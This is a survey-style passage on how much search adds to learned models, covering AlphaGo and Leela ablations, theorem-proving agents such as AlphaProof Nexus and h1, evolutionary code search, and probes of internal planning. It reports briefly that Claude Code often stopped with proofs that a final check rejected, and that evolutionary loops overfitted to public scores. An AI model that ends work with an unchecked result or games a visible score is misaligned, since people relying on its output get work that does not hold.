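Leela's developers have since replaced their convolutional networks with transformers. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the policy network of one transformer, BT4, was 270 Elo points stronger without search than their best convolutional network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and compares it with Ruoss and colleagues' earlier transformer. Without search, the 191-million-parameter Chessformer network was rated 2,374 when it played its policy's first choice and 2,466 when it compared the values of all legal moves, against 2,299 for the earlier transformer. The policy version used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

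Leela's network also learned from search. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 nodes per move, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy output learns to match the visit counts of a tree search. Stockfish also remains a popular source of training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to train a network for tests on unfamiliar boards.

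Miłosz and colleagues removed search from the last stage of training. They continued training the released Leela network through self-play with no tree search, so it learned only from the results and values of those games. Their best version gained 17 Elo points, give or take 8, and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original. They picked it from many configurations, so some of the gain is probably luck. But the experiment was small, at 2,000 training steps and about two million positions, and the network was already very strong. AlphaGo's policy network, which started out much weaker, improved far more from searchless self-play in 2016. We can't tell from either result how strong a chess network could become if trained from scratch with AlphaZero's full budget and no search.

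Without search, Leela's network mainly lacks the ability to calculate long lines exactly. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions with a forced checkmate, where it had to find a winning move at every step. It solved 99.9% of those with a mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8% but it lost 258 Elo points in actual play, so high puzzle scores are weak evidence of playing strength.

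A neural network sometimes captures features of a position that a very large search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using one of these transformers, escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish still evaluated the game as completely winning for itself after examining 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed that way for more than 100 moves.

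The strongest chess programs all still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the computer rating list for 19 April 2026, with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. These ratings can't be compared directly with the ones above, which come from different pools of opponents. Leela with its transformer has also beaten Stockfish in several online events, including the knockout TCEC Cup 11. Nobody has found a reason to give up search when the goal is the best possible chess, though a network alone seems to be enough to beat nearly all humans at blitz. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4's policy network alone won all five games against a player rated above 2,100.

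Turning off the hand-written tree search may not remove all search, because the network may have learned to do some internally. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of learned planning inside an earlier Leela transformer.

### Why the credit has no unique division

An ablation measures what a part contributes when all the other parts are present. The 2016 tournament shows why ablation results for each part can't be converted into shares of AlphaGo's success, say, 60% for the networks and 40% for search.

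AlphaGo with only rollouts and tree search rated 1,457. Adding both networks raised it to 2,890, a gain of 1,433 points. If the policy network is added first, it contributes 959 points and the value network adds another 474. If the value network is added first, it contributes 620 and the policy network 813. The results differ because each network adds less when the other is already present, and we have no basis in the data for preferring either order. Averaging the two gives 886 points for the policy network and 547 for the value network, but this is a convention for dividing the gain and doesn't measure anything further about AlphaGo.

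It is even harder to tell how much of a system's playing strength comes from its networks and how much from search. For AlphaGo Zero, we would need a version whose network had never learned from a search, and Silver and colleagues' tournament didn't include one.

Parts don't always interact this strongly, so how far their contributions overlap has to be measured for each system. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, better training targets added 21.8 points to the median and better training data added 20.0. Together they added 43.6, which is close to the sum. The median hides differences between tasks, however, since two of the eight did best when search chose the training moves but did not supply the targets.

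A stronger network can make the whole system weaker if it slows the search. In 2016, Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the version with the larger network won 5% of its games against the standard version. The larger network took more than eleven times as long to evaluate a position, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

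## Experiments that simplify the search around language models

Removing tree search from a chess or Go network lowers its rating by hundreds of Elo points. Researchers have run similar tests on systems built around language models, and performance often drops only slightly. A simple loop, in which a strong model makes an attempt, gets a checker's response and tries again, has matched several much more elaborate searches on the same budget, though not all of them. None of these experiments removed the checker.

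### AlphaProof Nexus with parts removed

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind framework for agents that try to prove open mathematical problems in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues used it to build four agents, labelled A to D.

All four agents start from a Lean file that states the theorem and leaves a placeholder where the proof should be. In agent A, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean compiles it after each edit, and any error message goes back to Gemini. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, Gemini adds a comment with lessons from the session, and the next session starts from that file. Several copies of the agent can run in parallel without sharing information.

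Agent B can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed. Agent C instead has ten copies share a population of unfinished proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks these proofs seven at a time, and the program turns the rankings into Elo ratings. To choose where the next session starts, it favours proofs with a high value of

*q* + 0.2 · √*V* / (1 + *v*)

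where *q* is the proof's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, *v* is the number of times the search has already used it, and *V* is the total number of uses. This is AlphaZero's selection rule without the policy network's probability. Agent D has both AlphaProof and the shared population.

Agent D attempted 353 Erdős problems, open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and solved nine. One of them, problem 125, had been open since 1996. It concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets. Agent D proved that they don't. In one session, AlphaProof closed every gap in Gemini's plan except one. Gemini split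 that gap into three smaller lemmas, using the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal, and AlphaProof proved all three.

The nine solutions cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the same nine problems, and agent A solved all of them. They compared costs in detail on six of the nine. Agent D cost between a fifth and a half as much as agents A and B on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the other four.

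Problem 125 shows the largest benefit from the extra machinery. Each agent had ten trials, with ten copies of the model in each.

| Agent | Added to Gemini and Lean | Trials that solved problem 125 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 10% |
| B | AlphaProof | 20% |
| C | Shared population | 0% |
| D | AlphaProof and shared population | 50% |

The two additions seem to have worked better together than separately. But five successes against one is weak evidence, because if agents A and D were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven.

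The choice of problems also limits the comparison. Agent A ran only on problems that agent D had already solved, so it had no chance to solve any that agent D had missed. It also had 100 attempts at each problem, and could easily have missed problem 125 in a single sweep of all 353. We therefore don't know whether agent A would have solved more or fewer than nine problems.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the search. With either of two smaller Gemini models, agent A solved none of the nine problems, even with 100 copies and 24 hours. Giving one of these models AlphaProof as a tool didn't help. By itself, AlphaProof's tree search also solved none with about 64 TPU-hours per problem, although it ran without the test-time reinforcement learning it needed for the hardest olympiad problems.

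Tsoukalas and colleagues chose agent D for the main run because, when they were planning the run, simpler loops did poorly on competition problems. They attribute agent A's later success to better language models and feedback from Lean, and expect agent D's remaining advantage to shrink.

### One long attempt in place of a designed workflow

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) extends the plain loop with a harness that keeps one model working on one Lean file. The model edits the file, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and try out fragments of a proof. When it submits its work or reaches a limit on turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, a language model condenses the session into a summary, and a new session starts from the current file. This continues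 until a proof passes or the money runs out.

h1 does not require the model to break a problem into parts, and it keeps no tree or population of alternatives. It does have detailed instructions about persistence, which forbid the summary from calling a problem open, impossible or too hard, because the model in the next session would take that as a fact and stop. With these instructions, single attempts at six Erdős problems did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, at the same $150 limit per attempt.

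New theorem-proving workflows often appear alongside stronger models or larger budgets, which makes it hard to tell what the workflow contributed. Attempt counts aren't comparable across systems, since one attempt can include 16 revisions of a proof plan in one system and 50 rounds of repair in another. Moalla and colleagues therefore compared workflows by cost, using the same model where they could.

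One test compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which draws up a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them, on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition. Goedel-Architect solved 597 problems at $1.47 each, taking the best of four runs that started from informal proofs. With the same main model, h1 solved 598 in one run at an estimated $1.08 each. In another comparison, Goedel-Architect reached 642 problems at $5.80 each, against $6.32 for h1, but it used a cheaper model for part of the work.

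To compare h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, Moalla and colleagues ran h1, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16 times on each of the six Erdős problems for which Tsoukalas and colleagues had plotted costs. The table shows the average success rates over these problems.

| System | Attempts | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 68.75% |
| h1 | 3 | 79.73% |
| Nexus agent A | 1 | 35.67% |
| Nexus agent A | 10 | 81.82% |
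| Nexus agent D (ten copies of the model) | 1 | 71.67% |

These final success rates are not adjusted for cost. One attempt with h1 did almost as well as agent D and nearly twice as well as agent A. In the last two rows, which both use ten copies of the model, independent copies of agent A solved more of these problems on average than copies that shared a population and could call AlphaProof.

The cost comparison leaves out problem 125, which h1 never solved. On the other five, one h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $121. Agent D succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and three attempts with agent A succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191.

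These costs are averages over successful searches only, which can be misleading. Moalla and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves a problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Its successes cost $12 on average, but it spends an average of $20.80 per attempt. Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't publish what their failed attempts cost, so nobody outside Google DeepMind can compare the costs with failures included. For h1 alone, including the failures raises the cost of that 82.5% success rate from $121 to $138.

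All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended in Lean timeouts from which it couldn't recover. They count as failures in the table and account for all of agent D's lead over a single h1 attempt. But these failures reflect a problem with h1's connection to Lean, so they don't show whether the proof requires an evolutionary search.

A theorem about permutation groups is a better example of a workflow that helped. MerLean, which plans a proof as a set of linked steps, proved it in just over three hours with a 32-step plan. Using the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed in eleven attempts that cost $6,000 in total, but it later succeeded with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with specialised workflows on 707 benchmark problems and found a clear advantage for the workflow only on this theorem and problem 125.

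They also ran h1 on 236 targets that a public collection listed as open, and it settled eight. This partly addresses the concern about selection, since no elaborate system had first identified these problems as solvable. But no elaborate system attempted the same set under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show how h1 compares with one.

### The interface to Lean

Plain loops differ a great deal. AxProverBase, another simple harness, has the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69 with the same model and budget. In 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, Lean stopped at a reference to a nonexistent library file before checking the proof itself. This error can't occur in h1, because the file already loads all of Mathlib.

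Moalla and colleagues also removed parts of h1. Without the tools for searching Mathlib, testing fragments and inspecting definitions, it solved 49 of the Putnam problems instead of 69. When h1 used a stronger model, removing the same tools reduced its score on FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, from 63 to 49. Restoring any one of the search tools, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss.

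How often h1 starts a new session matters too. It solved 50 Putnam problems with one turn per session, 72 with ten, and 60 with 200. Very short sessions throw away useful context, and very long ones seem to make the model perform worse, even though rereading old text takes little compute.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the model determines when to stop. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems using its own tools and 73 using h1's prompt and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83 with the same model. Moalla and colleagues examined 30 problems from FATE-X and the Putnam set that h1 solved but on which Claude Code stopped normally without an acceptable proof. In 28 of them, the final check rejected the file Claude Code left. A large part of what h1 provides is therefore an outside program that rejects bad proofs and makes the model continue.

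People designed all of this, so h1 is simple only in how it searches.

### A test on 492 conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran agent D on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) turned the same conjectures into a benchmark at the research organisation Epoch AI. His agent is a basic loop in which a model can run commands, edit text and check its remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 (30%). GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

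The cost per success was similar: $6 to $10 for the basic loop and roughly $10 for agent D. But agent D used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The threefold gap therefore combines the effects of the model and the loop, and we can't separate them.

The two totals also differ in how carefully people checked them. Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed their 44 by hand to check that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Adamczewski didn't do this for the 147, and he thinks some of the 492 statements are probably wrong, which may make them easier to resolve.

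A smaller experiment in the same study isolates the effect of the loop better. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, Adamczewski gave models a more complex agent that could delegate work to subagents, keep a to-do list and store notes. This didn't change accuracy, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers. Spending more raised accuracy by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

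### Two samplers against an evolutionary loop

The evidence on evolutionary loops such as AlphaEvolve's is similar but weaker. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve.

One of the methods, repeated sampling, sends the same prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly and keeps the best program. The other, sequential sampling, generates programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt also includes three programs that ran successfully in the previous round, along with their scores. The method picks these three at random, regardless of score. After ten rounds, it starts over without any of the earlier programs.

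Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems on which Google DeepMind had tested AlphaEvolve. All three methods reached the same value on two problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat repeated sampling by five to two and lost to sequential sampling by four to three. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the result against sequential sampling is best read as a draw.

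The two samplers did better on ten programming contest problems. Each method produced 50 programs per problem, and both samplers beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Another test used ten machine-learning competitions and compared the samplers with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six, while repeated sampling beat it on only two. Showing the model its earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, even when the search doesn't select them for quality.

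The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both samplers slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's particular mistakes.

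The largest improvement came from changing the problem. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, and lower scores are better. AlphaEvolve and the three methods all searched the same family of functions, with three adjustable coefficients, and improved the previous best score from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the functions to have more terms and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. All three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. None of the search programs could have made this change, because people had fixed the family of functions in advance.

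On the kissing number problem, none of the low-budget methods came close to AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions. Both samplers reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The samplers' lack of selection can't fully explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve uses an evolutionary loop and also fell short. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

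### What changed during 121 evolutionary runs

Final scores don't show how an evolutionary loop improved its programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 steps. A language model then labeled every edit with one or more of nine types.

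The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.61 times as high for edits that made a program more efficient as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for edits that changed a program's overall structure. Edits that brought in outside software had the highest ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and this was the only type on which the language model and a human checker agreed poorly.

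Most of the 100 steps produced programs that did not lead to the final best one. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of six generations on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. The model also often restored code it had removed. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines it added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since short lines of code recur in any program.

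Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from finding good numerical settings. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed and used a standard optimisation method to try 24 combinations of settings. On 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the full evolutionary run. In one case it reached 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run. Ordinary tuning could often have replaced the second half of these runs, but it started from programs that the evolutionary search had found in the first half.

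On the programming contest problems, the search uses a public score, but the contest ranks programs on private tests, and gains in the public score sometimes didn't carry over to those tests. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same private tests.

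Gideoni and colleagues saw a related effect when they used search methods to design multi-step procedures for answering mathematics questions. The winning procedures had partly been lucky on a small, noisy test, and a search that tries more candidates has more chances to find a lucky one. Their scores fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, compared with about five for a majority vote among several answers.

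### Cases where search components mattered

In Google DeepMind's own ablations of AlphaEvolve, by contrast, removing any one of five components made the results clearly worse. The team tested this on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication methods and finding kissing numbers. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far. The other versions dropped the background information in the prompt, the evolving instructions, the ability to change a whole file, or the larger language model.

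The version without evolution is close to repeated sampling, so this result conflicts with what Gideoni and colleagues found on several problems. The tasks may explain part of the difference. AlphaEvolve's 48-step matrix method took 15 successive changes to a program, and a model that starts over each time would have to make them all at once. Google DeepMind also chose two tasks on which AlphaEvolve had already succeeded, so they probably suit it.

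AlphaProof also solved more olympiad problems when Hubert and colleagues gave its search more computation without further training, with the largest gain in number theory. This shows that AlphaProof's network benefits from more search, but not that tree search is the best use of the extra computation. Testing that fairly would require giving a plain loop the same amount.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, make the most direct case for elaborate evolutionary search. Their open-source system combines islands, prompts that evolve along with the programs, and an archive that keeps the best program of each kind. It alternates between refining a good program, with that program's ancestors in the prompt, and exploring new approaches without those ancestors. Compared with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same language models and budget, it found the best solution on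 six of nine problem instances. They conclude from their ablations that no single component is enough and that the best results come from combining them.

CodeEvolve also did well with a small open-weight model of 30 billion parameters, beating AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of using a leading commercial model. Its main weakness was on two problems about inequalities, where AlphaEvolve scored substantially better.

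These results show that some evolutionary loops are better than others. But the matched comparison tested CodeEvolve only against two other elaborate systems, one of which, ShinkaEvolve, had performed about as well as sequential sampling. We therefore can't infer from CodeEvolve's wins how it would do against a simple sampler with a good prompt.

### Model strength, budget and formulation

Differences between the language models explain most of the disagreement. In 2023, FunSearch's model mainly supplied a variety of ideas, and the search loop had to pick out the rare good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan a proof, read Lean's error messages and change its approach within a single session, so it does some of the work that used to require an outside search. MerLean's lead on the permutation-group theorem disappeared when h1 used a newer model, although MerLean would probably have improved with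 that model too.

Search does not always make up for a weak model. CodeEvolve's small model did well at packing circles, where the evaluator rewards every small improvement. The smaller Gemini models solved no Erdős problems, with or without AlphaProof, and Lean gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. Nobody has tested these Gemini models with a shared population.

The budget also matters. A shared population wastes money on easy problems, which is why agent D cost more on four of the six. On hard problems, sharing partial results can save more than it costs. For h1, one long attempt was cheaper than several shorter ones up to a point, but the highest success rates required repeated attempts. A comparison at $20 may therefore be a poor guide to a run that costs thousands.

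The way a problem is formulated can matter more than the search method. On the Fourier problem, using a wider family of functions improved results far more than any choice of search method did, and better access to Lean nearly quadrupled one model's score. If two systems differ in these respects, we can learn very little about their search algorithms by comparing their final scores.

Moalla and colleagues present their results as a case of the bitter lesson, and Adamczewski reads his the same way. Both sets of results fit Sutton's expectation that hand-designed workflows help for a while and then lose their advantage to general methods. But keeping a population of unfinished proofs is a general search method that contains no knowledge of number theory, and Sutton named search as one of the two methods that scale. In these experiments, the learned model took over work from hand-written search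 as well as from human knowledge of the subject. This is good evidence that hand-written search isn't necessary for this kind of mathematics, but not that search is useless, since h1's model still tries, tests and abandons ideas for hours at a time.

The evidence supports Marcus's argument for neurosymbolic AI more strongly on checking than on search. Every successful system here kept Lean or an evaluator, and Claude Code's rejected proofs show why checking is needed. His expectation that systems would need more built-in parts as they moved away from games looks weaker. AlphaProof had a specially trained network and a tree search with special rules for subgoals, while h1 reaches open research problems without either.

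Larger projects could again require more built-in parts. h1 works on a single file, while Moalla and colleagues note that OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem involved about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Work on that scale needs coordination. The researchers suggest letting the agents communicate freely instead of fixing a hierarchy in advance, but they haven't tested this.

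## Studies of whether networks learn to search internally

A chess network that plays without tree search may still do some searching internally, but "internal search" can mean three different things.

A network has stored the results of search if it selects the kind of move a search would choose, without computing the moves that would follow. It performs fixed-depth look-ahead if it represents later moves, up to a limit set by its layers or training, and uses them to choose the current one. A general search procedure continues for as long as the problem requires, and still works if the goal or rules change. MCTS is general because a programmer can give it the rules of shogi instead of chess.

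Researchers can't tell from a good move alone whether a network searched internally to find it, so they study the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as the move a player will make two turns later. If it predicts well, the activations probably contain that information. Since the probe might be computing the answer itself, researchers also train one on a network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy.

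A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs, even though counting in twos requires no plan.

To test whether a network uses a plan represented in its activations, researchers change some of those activations while the network is running and check whether its output changes as expected. They can set activations to zero, add a pattern that represents a different plan, or copy in activations from another input, a technique called activation patching.

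### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used both methods on a 15-layer policy network from Leela Chess Zero, run without tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

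The researchers ran Leela's network on each chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's network but hardly affected a weaker one, so the effects were less likely to come from simple patterns.

Patching the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. This reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

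Jenner and colleagues also found a route this information takes through the network. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, link each square to the others with varying strength. One head often links the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that link, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

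These results come from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, dropping those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela's network got wrong. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, or that it compares several lines of play.

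Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes predicted the seventh move only slightly better than they did on a random network, so it seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network had no clear preference between two good moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that the network considers more than one continuation. But the effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved, and some attention heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation.

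Look-ahead can also find the right move even when the network plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Patching and probing showed the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, so the look-ahead mechanism was working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

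Leela's network therefore seems to combine fixed-depth look-ahead with learned preferences about what good moves look like, and the preferences sometimes override the look-ahead. Some of its knowledge of tactics may consist of stored patterns. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identifies a feature in the newer BT4 network that responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. The feature is right 67% of the time, and a stored pattern could explain it as well as look-ahead could.

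### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Leela's network was trained to match the results of tree search, so it may have learned to look ahead from those examples. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a cleaner test because researchers have trained networks on it using rewards alone. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Since boxes can't be pulled, one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

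Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The researchers gave it no model of the game and used no tree search in training or play. The table compares it with other networks after a billion training steps.

| Network | Planning method built into its design | Levels solved |
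|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' recurrent network | None | 99% |
| Large residual network | None | 96% |
| I2A | Simulation of possible futures | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Repeated updates of each square's value | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning methods did worse than the best general ones, as Sutton would expect. One of them, I2A, had solved 90% of levels in its developers' original tests, under somewhat different conditions. But other built-in structure helped. The best network's memory has a place for each square of the grid, and a recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of levels.

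Guez and colleagues also made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move. The extra computation improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, which suggests that it was planning while it waited. The recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve with the extra steps.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a network of the same design. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

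Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activations to make the long route its plan. Altering the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Interventions based on random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The network was therefore using these plans to choose its moves, at least in levels made for the experiment.

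Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time for computation.

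The same paper distinguishes having a plan from searching, which it defines as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network calculated a value for each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's memory contains several grids of numbers for each direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box there will go right. The weights extend each path by a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another path can take its place. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

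This is much closer to search, since the network develops alternatives, rejects bad ones and settles on one. But it compares them crudely. The numbers don't measure path length, and the network tends to choose a short path only because that path reaches the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network has learned an objective of its own, which would matter for safety.

The procedure only partly carries over to larger levels. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the network's output stage so that it could run on grids larger than those in training. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 within the original size. On simple zigzag corridors, it solved every grid up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however much time it was given. In the later study, after studying the learned method, the researchers made the weights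 that extend paths 1.4 times as large, which let the network handle longer paths and solve a 40×40 level.

### Planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, so planning means working out a later word in advance and using it to choose the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen require evidence of both steps, from interventions as well as probes. In one of their tests, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" rather than "a", it must already represent "accountant".

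Researchers tested whether the Qwen-3 family of open models could choose between "a" and "an" to suit a word they had not yet written. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly, while the smallest models always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features that represented the planned word, the models that had succeeded became less likely to produce "an". Amplifying those features helped the models that had failed.

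Longer plans were rare. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" in advance, and this representation influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

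Where a model stores rhyme information also matters for judging whether it plans ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a test that alters a model's activations at a single early position and checks whether the rhyme changes several words later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in experiments of this kind, most open models with up to 30 billion parameters kept the rhyme information at the last word of the first line. The next line has to rhyme with that word, so these models may be storing a sound to match rather than planning a sentence.

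Artificial tasks measure the depth of planning more precisely. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model was given a target at the end of one branch and had to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the start, so the model had to trace the links back from the target without writing anything down.

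| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with written reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Each model was trained on problems of only one depth and rewarded only for the final answer. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the method rather than carrying it out. They cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each backward step, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

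The training data can also determine whether a network learns a real algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine whether two points are connected in graphs up to 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps across, or 27 steps with three layers. The network learns the algorithm if most of the training graphs are within that limit, but if most are too large, it learns a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

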